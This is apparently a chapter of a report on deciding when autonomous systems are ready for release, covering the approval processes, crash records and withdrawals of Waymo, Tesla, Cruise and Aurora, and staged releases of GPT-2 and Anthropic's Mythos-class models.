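Several criteria balance each other. A car that stopped in every uncertain situation would avoid many crashes, but it would do badly on impeded progress because it would block traffic and make other vehicles more likely to hit it.

Waymo also compares its cars' predicted crash rates with a benchmark drawn from actual human crashes, and their ability to avoid collisions with that of a model driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. The model driver is closer to Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver, and is much harder to beat.

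### Who reviews the evidence and who approves

At Waymo, each method has an owner who proposes its targets and reports on how a new release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and business leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves the release. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation starts, which makes them harder to change after the results are in.

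The board can also approve a release with restrictions. It can leave out a difficult condition such as dense fog, update a few cars at a time, cap the miles the fleet may drive, or give more of those miles to cities the company knows well. These forms of staged release limit the damage if the prediction is wrong.

The twelve criteria have no fixed overall pass mark. Favarò and colleagues say that a single failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable, although a single event has blocked an entire deployment in the past. The board has to use some judgment because nobody has a good way to add the risk of hacking to the risk of an illegal turn, but this also leaves it free to excuse a bad result.

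Everyone in this process works for Waymo. A separate team writes the safety case and tests its reasoning, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. These checks should catch honest mistakes, but they offer less protection if the whole company is in a hurry.

### Adding snow

Waymo's published record covers cities with no appreciable snowfall. Suppose that the company wanted to add snow to the conditions in which its cars may drive. Under the published method, the process might go like this:

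1. Engineers define the new condition narrowly, perhaps as light snow on plowed city streets, with ice storms excluded.
2. The method owners propose targets for driving in that condition. The steering committee reviews them and the Safety Board approves them.
3. Engineers list the new hazards, such as snow on the sensors, hidden lane markings and longer stopping distances. They write requirements for each, for instance that the car must detect a blocked sensor and pull over safely.
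4. The company tests the car in simulation, on a closed course and on public roads. It would compare the predicted crash rate with that of people driving in snow, and look closely at pedestrians who walk in the road because the sidewalks are covered. It would also check how often cars get stuck on hills, where they might block an ambulance.
5. The board approves light snow in one city, with a few cars and a cap on mileage.
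6. Staff compare the first weeks with the predictions, then widen the approval or withdraw it.

The fourth step would depend heavily on simulation, because few of the millions of miles Waymo drives each week would be in light snow. Human drivers in Waymo's current cities have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. By the earlier formula for failure-free trials, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 800,000 miles in light snow without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. For serious injuries, they would need about 14 million.

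The mileage cap limits the risk from this uncertainty. Even if the engineers could not tell whether the cars would have 0.7 or 4 injury crashes per million miles in snow, a cap of 100,000 miles would keep the expected number below one.

### The limits Waymo does not publish

Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets. Their criterion for high-severity situations uses the placeholder ">X%". They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use, and they refer to other papers that explain how Waymo set some of its targets.

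Waymo publishes its mileage in each city, a list of its crashes, and the human crash rates it compares them with. Outsiders can use these to check how its cars performed after release, but not whether a particular version met its targets, how narrowly it passed, or whether the board loosened a target beforehand. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes the crash data as a test of the company's predictions, but it would be a much better test if the company published those predictions.

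Virginia's 98% rule for police face recognition is easy to check but narrow. Waymo considers far more of what could go wrong, but it asks the public to trust its judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares them with people driving in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
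|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |

According to Waymo, average human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars over that distance. The figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had 58.

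The analysis applies methods from peer-reviewed papers to a longer record. The largest of these, the study of 56.7 million miles, also found 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The newer data show a similar pattern at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected for human drivers. This reduction is probably smaller because a self-driving car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

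The difference also depends on the city. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates were fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but human drivers in San Francisco had nearly three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Los Angeles. The 82% figure therefore depends partly on where Waymo operates, and it could fall if the company expands to places where people crash less.

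#### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with crashes reported to the police and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles and has since suspended service. It then makes three adjustments.

The benchmark for human drivers counts vehicles that crash, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A company's records count its own cars, so comparing them with a rate of one crash per 200 miles would make the company look twice as bad as it is.

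It gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most. Crash rates are usually higher in dense areas, and a citywide average would not show this.

Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not apply the correction to its comparison of serious injuries.

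#### What independent researchers dispute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four cities, although Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin through June 2026. The two Austin results don't necessarily conflict, since they cover different periods and the institute also counted crashes in which nobody was hurt. Overall, the study supports Waymo's main claim, but its figure is less favorable than Waymo's.

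David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative raises a more basic objection, that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Waymo cannot compare itself with human taxi drivers because there is no public data on their crashes and mileage. It also does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo's benchmark is ordinary driving in the same area, so Zipper is right that it does not describe an equivalent trip. It is the better comparison for judging what happens when robotaxis replace average drivers, but not for choosing between a Waymo and a sober professional driver.

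Koopman and Widen objected that human drivers have older cars with fewer safety features. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly answered this objection with a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of human drivers' cars explains little of the gap.

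Crashes that set off airbags have fallen as much as injuries have, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. So the drop in injuries is probably not just because Waymo's cars have no driver to injure and sometimes carry nobody. The limits on where the cars drive matter more. Quartz reports analysts' concern that they keep to urban roads Waymo has already mapped, so their safety record is poor evidence about country roads or snowstorms. The safety record also combines many versions of the software, so a fault in the newest one could take months to show up in the average.

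#### What the data can show about deaths

Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the national rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo's total would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The national rate also includes freeways and rural roads, so it is a poor match for city streets.

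Waymo acknowledges this and reports deaths together with serious injuries rather than separately. The reduction in this combined category is large, but it does not rule out a rare fault that is nearly always fatal.

Waymo also tested its software in simulation by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replacing one of the drivers with the software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These results show that the software might prevent many deaths that people cause, but simulations of human crashes can't measure how many deaths it might cause in ways that people do not.

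### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla chose the kind of product that Google had abandoned. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software requires the customer to supervise the car. The supervised version had 1.74 million active subscriptions by the end of September 2026, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. Tesla uses a modified version of the same software in its robotaxis.

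Tesla's leaders announced its robotaxis long before they were ready. In April 2019 the chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that Tesla would have more than a million on the road the following year. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimated the number of 2026-model Tesla robotaxis at 1,000 in October 2026. In early 2026 executives also spoke of expanding to seven new areas within the year. Forecasts like these can pressure a company to lower its threshold for removing the driver, though they do not show that Tesla did.

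#### Removing the safety monitors

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor inside (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. According to an estimate in Fortune (2026), the fleet had by then driven roughly 800,000 miles and had 14 crashes.

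That was weak evidence for removing the monitors. At Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, human drivers would average about 2.6 injury crashes over 800,000 miles, and would have none about 7% of the time by chance. Even a perfect record would have fallen just short of the usual 95% confidence standard, and Tesla's was not perfect. The monitors may also have prevented some crashes, so the record could not show how the cars would perform without them.

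Outsiders could not learn much from Tesla's crash reports either, because in February 2026 the company was still withholding every crash description as confidential business information, while Waymo and other competitors published theirs. Tesla had also taken five months to add to one report that the crash had put someone in the hospital, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026).

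Tesla started very small. Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026) found one car operating without a monitor in March. Like Waymo's mileage caps, starting small limited the harm a mistaken decision to remove the monitor could do.

#### Are the driverless cars more dangerous than people?

Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, said Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident. "Notable" has no fixed meaning, so the claim is hard to check. Tesla also publishes a safety comparison for Full Self-Driving (FSD), where it acknowledges that differences between its data and the government's could skew the result. When a customer is supervising FSD, a low crash rate partly reflects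 the customer's driving.

The crash reports to NHTSA are more useful. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from the newsletter Motorhead (2026), counts 43 robotaxi crashes through September 2026. Cars with no monitor had 24 of these crashes in nearly two million miles. They had three a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September.

The cars were also driving much more, so the increase in crashes does not show that they became more dangerous. 苏 reports that driverless mileage grew about eightfold in the third quarter. That implies six crashes in roughly 250,000 miles by the end of June, and 18 in about 1.75 million miles over the next three months. The crash rate per mile seems to have fallen by more than half, though six crashes are too few to be sure.

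Critics have also overstated the gap between Tesla and human drivers. EVXL compared Tesla's rate while it used monitors, one crash every 57,000 miles, with a human rate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. But the human figure counts a crash once even when it involves several vehicles. If each vehicle is counted, people have a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles. Tesla must also report minor contact that most drivers would never report to the police.

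Injuries allow a fairer comparison. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the driverless cars. If that was the only one, the rate is about 0.5 per million miles, well below Waymo's benchmark of 3.25 for human drivers in Austin, and the difference is probably not due to chance. But a second injury crash would make the result inconclusive, and Tesla has been late to report an injury before. The benchmark also reflects the streets Waymo uses, while Tesla's cars operate in several cities. Two million miles is therefore not enough to support Motorhead's title or to show that Tesla's cars match Waymo's.

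#### Driving from a distance

Tesla has removed the human driver from the car, but remote operators still do some of the driving. Motorhead found that a remote operator was steering in five of the crashes. In at least four of those five, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself. Three of the five happened after Tesla began removing the monitors.

Waymo also has people who help its cars remotely, but they give the car information and leave the driving to the software. Motorhead found no crash involving a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Remote driving can be a sensible way to move a stranded car, but it adds a source of error, since the operator sees the street through cameras and takes over in situations the software couldn't handle. A developer that relies on remote driving should count it as part of the system when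 judging readiness.

#### A car with no steering wheel

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and on the same day NHTSA began examining the process and data behind Tesla's certification, including whether the company had treated some standards as not applying to the car (*NHTSA's Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification (2026)*). It sent Tesla 21 requests, with answers due by October 30.

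Tesla's Cybercab crashed eight times in the first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. The details are less alarming than the total. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the crashes happened in driverless service at about five miles per hour or less, while the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board.

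In October NHTSA also began considering a petition about alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis in school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and the agency has not decided whether to investigate. Under Waymo's criteria, such speeding would count as a failure to obey the rules of the road even if no child was hurt, but it would not show up in a comparison of crash rates.

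## Why have self-driving companies withdrawn cars they had judged ready?

Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023, three weeks after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and never again carried passengers without a driver. Waymo has pulled its cars off freeways twice in 2026. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, put a person back in the driver's seat within weeks of its driverless launch in 2025. In each case, the problem was more specific than the vehicles' overall crash rate.

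### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless trips across the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars, had Cruise halve its fleet. Cruise still wanted to expand, and had arranged to discuss this with the DMV's director on October 3.

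At about 9:30 on the evening before that meeting, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and the collision threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver left the scene. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

The fullest account is a filing by Cruise (2024), which contains an investigation it commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent doubted that the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian, and a human driver would probably have hit her too. She landed in the car's lane about 0.8 seconds before the impact, and the car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour when it reached her.

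The car's own failures caused the dragging. Just before the impact, its laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and classed the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from registering this. It drove on, reaching 7.7 miles per hour, until a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels triggered a stop. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have continued without investigating.

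A rule to pull over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash, but it became dangerous when someone was under the car. Within about a month, Cruise had a software update that it said would have kept the car still.

On the afternoon after the crash, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the cars' overall safety record didn't justify it. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. He was probably right, since Cruise's cars had previously driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. But that record gave little indication of what a car would do the next time someone ended up underneath it, and the rest of the fleet was still running the same software as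 the car that had dragged the woman. Cruise could also have considered a measure short of grounding, such as making every car stay still after a collision until a remote operator had checked.

### What Cruise told regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. Notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing describe the dragging as the "biggest issue". But the team planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions. The engineer playing the video had a poor internet connection.

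| Audience | What Cruise first showed or said | How the dragging came out |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that cut out; written reports on October 3 and 10 that left out the dragging | Cruise sent the full video on the afternoon of October 3 and corrected its written account a month later |
| DMV | A video, though the two sides disagree about whether it showed the dragging | Another government agency told the DMV; Cruise supplied the full video on October 13 |
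| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, without technical trouble | Officials saw the car move again and asked about it |
| Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that did not mention it | Cruise sent the full video on October 19, with a written answer that still left out the dragging |
| Reporters | A shortened video, and a statement that the car stopped immediately | Forbes reported it on October 6, quoting a local politician |

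The press statement was accurate as far as its writers knew when they drafted it shortly after midnight. Cruise kept giving it to reporters into the afternoon, hours after senior leaders had discussed the dragging and decided not to correct the statement. The leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed Cruise's car for the whole crash and did not mention the Nissan.

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found no proof that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. The firm's best argument is that a company planning a cover-up probably would not have sent the full video to one regulator the same day and played it repeatedly to three city departments. But some employees recalled that colleagues were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

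The law firm's finding should be treated with caution. The firm did not interview the regulators, and Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that its clients included both Cruise and GM and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Cruise later admitted more than the firm had found. According to the Justice Department, the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement. That admission concerns the written report to NHTSA, not the meetings.

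The investigation's evidence of poor management is more persuasive. Nobody was in overall charge of briefing officials, and different employees went to each meeting. The chief legal officer said he attended the DMV briefing without knowing about the dragging. A paralegal prepared the reports to NHTSA with little supervision from the company's lawyers. Cruise disbanded its crisis team within a day of the crash.

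### The lost permit and GM's exit

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 because it judged that the cars could not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and because it found that Cruise's failure to mention the dragging had hindered its ability to assess the cars. Quinn Emanuel's description of the suspension as a self-inflicted wound fits only the second reason. The DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, but by staying silent Cruise lost the chance to present the fault and a remedy together to a regulator that still trusted it.

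To get the permit back, Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, show how it had tested its changes, and say why it had not shared complete information at first. Cruise could meet the first two demands by improving its software, but not the third.

Cruise soon stopped driverless service in every city and recalled 950 cars. It later suspended supervised and manual driving too while it reviewed its procedures. Vogt left, and so did nine others in December, including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams. The company also cut its workforce by 24%.

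In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and moved the work into driver assistance for its own cars. GM made this decision for business reasons and did not conclude that the cars could never be safe enough. The investigation did not settle whether they had been ready, because Quinn Emanuel left Cruise's engineering and safety processes outside its review and Exponent studied only the one crash.

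### Waymo's two retreats from the freeway

Waymo approached freeways slowly. Google's employees were using its test cars on freeways in 2012, with a person at the wheel. In January 2024, Waymo began driverless freeway trips in Phoenix for its own staff. It opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, and later added Miami and Austin.

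Waymo had to stop its public freeway rides about six months after they began. Its cars had driven past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 such entries. In June 2026 the company recalled more than 3,800 cars to correct the software, and it then returned to the freeways.

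The correction did not work well enough. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways," in the words of a spokesman quoted in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). The DMV called the repeated entries an imminent hazard and noted that they had continued despite an earlier restriction and the fixes Waymo made after similar incidents in May.

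The order did not become public until November 17. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. This wider pause came days after the DMV's finding, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the cars still carry passengers on city streets and that Waymo said it would continue testing with trained specialists.

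Two more recalls followed, each covering all 4,488 of Waymo's cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that Waymo had already sent out an update for the police-direction problem. Waymo still had no final remedy for the freeway problem on November 28 (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The California bar stays in place until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action.

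#### What the earlier approvals missed

Waymo's cars failed in three kinds of situation:

- Workers had closed a ramp or lane that is normally open.
- A patrol car was holding back traffic on a freeway.
- An officer was directing cars by hand at an intersection.

In all three cases, someone at the scene had temporarily overridden the road's usual rules. Driving along an open lane or passing a slow vehicle is nearly always right, much as pulling over after a collision was for Cruise's cars.

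Waymo's approval criteria already cover traffic law and the situations most likely to cause serious injury, so they probably did not leave out a relevant category. Either the tests included too few relevant closures, or the company accepted a failure rate that turned out to be too high. Outsiders can't tell which, because Waymo does not publish its targets.

Waymo's return to freeways after the first pause raises the question of how it knew that its correction worked. Suppose cars running the original software had entered one in every 1,000 closures they met. By the earlier rule of three, the corrected cars would have to meet about 3,000 closures without entering any before Waymo could say with 95% confidence that they did better. Simulation could supply many of these encounters, but only if it reproduced whatever had caused the cars to enter closures. The recalls give the number of failures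 but not the number of closures the cars handled correctly, so they don't show how often the software fails.

Waymo says it knows of no collisions or injuries connected with the closed-lane problem. This is limited evidence of safety, because the November recall involved only 11 entries. Even if none led to a collision, the true rate could be as high as almost one collision in four entries, at 95% confidence.

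### Aurora's returned observer

Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in the spring of 2025. In May, PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because some parts of the truck were prototypes. Aurora agreed, but maintained that its own tests showed an observer wasn't needed for safety. The software still did all the driving.

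PACCAR could have been right to be cautious about its parts even if Aurora was right about its software, because a self-driving system also includes the vehicle. A person who feels the brakes or steering going wrong can sometimes respond, so a truck with nobody on board needs parts that fail less often or have backups. PACCAR also had its own reputation to protect if one of its trucks crashed with nobody in the driver's seat.

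Aurora found another manufacturer that would accept trucks running without an observer before it had PACCAR's agreement. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora launched the second generation of its equipment in July 2026 on trucks made by International. These trucks can run without an observer, according to *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese report on the launch, but PACCAR and Volvo were still deciding whether to allow this in theirs.

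By the end of June, Aurora's system had driven nearly 440,000 miles. Even with no crashes, that distance would show with 95% confidence only that the trucks crash less than about seven times per million miles. Aurora is nevertheless preparing to expand. The freight carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks that use Aurora's system (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026). Aurora's manufacturing partner aims to be building trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026). In August, Aurora was among the first companies to receive permission to test heavy trucks in California, where the Teamsters union is suing the DMV over the new rules (Lockridge, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, 2026).

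### Who forced each withdrawal

| Withdrawal | Who forced it | How quickly | How far it reached | What a return required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | The DMV in California; Cruise chose to stop elsewhere | 22 days after the crash | Every driverless car, on every road | The cause, a tested fix and an explanation of the missing information |
| Waymo, November 2026 | The DMV in California; Waymo chose to stop elsewhere | Nearly six months after similar incidents in May | Freeways only | Proof of "effective corrective action" |
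| Aurora, 2025 | PACCAR | Within weeks of the launch | The driver's seat; the trucks kept running | PACCAR's consent, or another maker's truck |

PACCAR acted earliest and with the least disruption because it knew its own parts and Aurora, which needed its trucks, could not easily refuse. A regulator usually learns of a problem from an incident, and Cruise's silence further delayed its regulator in learning what had happened.

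The DMV restricted Waymo much less than it had Cruise, probably partly because Waymo can avoid its fault by keeping its cars off freeways, while a pedestrian can end up under a car on any city street. Trust may also have mattered, since a regulator can limit a restriction to the places where a fault occurs only if it believes the company's account of where those places are.

### Safer on average, unsafe in one place

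A fleet can avoid most of the crashes that human drivers would have and still be much more dangerous than human drivers in one situation. In an invented example, a fleet drives 100 million miles, 10,000 of them in or beside closed freeway lanes. The table compares the number of injury crashes the cars would have with the number human drivers would have over the same miles.

| | Human drivers | Self-driving cars |
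|---|---|---|
| Closed lanes | 0.1 | 10 |
| All other roads | 400 | 70 |
| Total | About 400 | 80 |

Overall, the cars have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but where road crews are working they are 100 times as dangerous. The overall figure is a good reason to prefer the cars to human drivers, but it doesn't justify accepting the ten crashes in closed lanes. If the company could keep its cars out of those lanes, it would have 70 crashes instead of 80. Vogt and West relied on their cars' overall record in the same way, when it would have been more useful to compare the fleet as it was with the same fleet after a fix.

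Keeping the cars out of closures is difficult because a car that fails to recognize a closure can't be relied on to avoid one. The limit has to follow a boundary that the car does recognize, such as the entrance to a freeway, which also excludes many safe miles. Suppose that 20 million of the fleet's miles are on freeways and that, outside the closures, crash rates there are the same as on other roads. The cars would have 24 injury crashes on freeways, including the ten in closed lanes. If human drivers took over all those miles, they would have about 80, so barring the cars from freeways would lead to 56 more injury crashes.

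The harm from California's freeway ban is probably lower. People have fewer injury crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets, and some passengers will take a slower Waymo ride instead of a human-driven car. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways, so its cars' safety advantage there is unproven. A car that enters a work zone at speed could kill several people at once, which a count of crashes does not reflect. The ban is therefore reasonable while Waymo works on a fix, but if its cars turn out to be much safer than people on the rest of the freeway, the ban becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts.

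Rare situations also become more frequent as fleets grow. Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles when they first injured a pedestrian. An event that happens once in five million miles would happen about 54 times in the 271 million driverless miles Waymo had completed by June 2026.

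## How did AI labs move models from restricted to general release?

AI labs have usually limited who may use a general-purpose model, because they can't confine it to safe settings the way a self-driving company can keep its cars off roads where they fail. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months of 2019, ending with the full model for everyone. In 2026 Anthropic released a model to selected cybersecurity defenders and, nine weeks later, released one about as capable to the public, relying on safeguards to prevent its use for hacking.

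### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values a model learns during training. The larger versions generally wrote more coherently. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI feared that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. It therefore published the smallest version first and studied the risks between releases.

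| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its news stories, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University. In an earlier test, in which a person selected GPT-2's better outputs, 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Kreps and McCain also found that readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

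OpenAI studied whether software could detect GPT-2's writing. A simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of the model but only 74% for the largest, when guessing would have been right half the time. In August, OpenAI estimated that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. By November, it had a better detector with an accuracy of about 95%. As with the face recognition watchlist, that accuracy could still produce mostly false alarms. If GPT-2 wrote 1% of the posts on a website and the detector classified about 95% of both GPT-2 and human posts correctly, about five in six of its alarms would be false.

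To study misuse by extremists, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. They found that the model could then produce consistent propaganda for each ideology, and that the extra training made its text much harder for an existing detector to catch.

OpenAI monitored online forums where people had spread disinformation or organized hate campaigns. It found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see what the groups most able to misuse the model, governments and sophisticated criminals, were doing.

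### Could any result have stopped the full release?

In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to release the largest version. It did not say which findings would be bad enough. It released the largest version in November, even though its partners had shown by then that people believed GPT-2's news stories and that extremists could adapt the model. OpenAI's own detector also fell well short of the accuracy the company had said a working system would need.

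OpenAI had a reasonable reply to at least the first result. It said it was more inclined to release the largest version because that version scored only 0.19 points higher for credibility than the one already public. But the same comparison would have counted against the previous release, which had raised the score by 0.65 points, more than three times as much. When OpenAI made that release, it said research on synthetic text had made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models.

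Outsiders' work probably mattered more than any of the studies. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, decided not to publish his copy after talking to other researchers, but a group from Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November, other developers had released larger models. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that withholding the last version would no longer stop a motivated person from getting something like it.

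That argument would have held even if the studies had produced worse results. Proof that people were using GPT-2 for fraud might have delayed the release while OpenAI warned the victims, but it would not have removed the copies. It is hard to think of a result in late 2019 that would have justified withholding the model permanently, though a much worse result in the spring, before the copies were public, might have done so.

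OpenAI also wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. This is an odd reason to take the last step, because staging a release is only useful as a safety measure if the developer is prepared to stop partway.

The delay did allow time for the detection research and for agreements that let outside researchers study the unreleased versions. The public lost fairly little, since people were already using the smaller versions to complete code and help with writing. OpenAI also had a strong reason to go slowly, because it was publishing the model's weights, the file of parameters that lets anyone run a copy, and a developer can't recall weights after publishing them. Even a plan to hold weights back for a while can fail. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers in 2022,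 and the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Anthropic's condition for releasing a Mythos-class model

Anthropic can change or withdraw its models because they run on servers that it or its cloud partners control. On April 7, 2026, it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

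Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to eventually release models of the same class. It said it first needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", and it planned to try them on a less dangerous model. This condition was clearer than most in the face recognition cases because it specified something Anthropic could build. Anthropic didn't say how well the safeguards had to work or who would decide.

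Anthropic then described its progress in three announcements:

- On May 22, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model.
- On June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that it had "yet to develop" them, and extended access to about 150 more organizations.
- On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and described its safeguards as robust enough.

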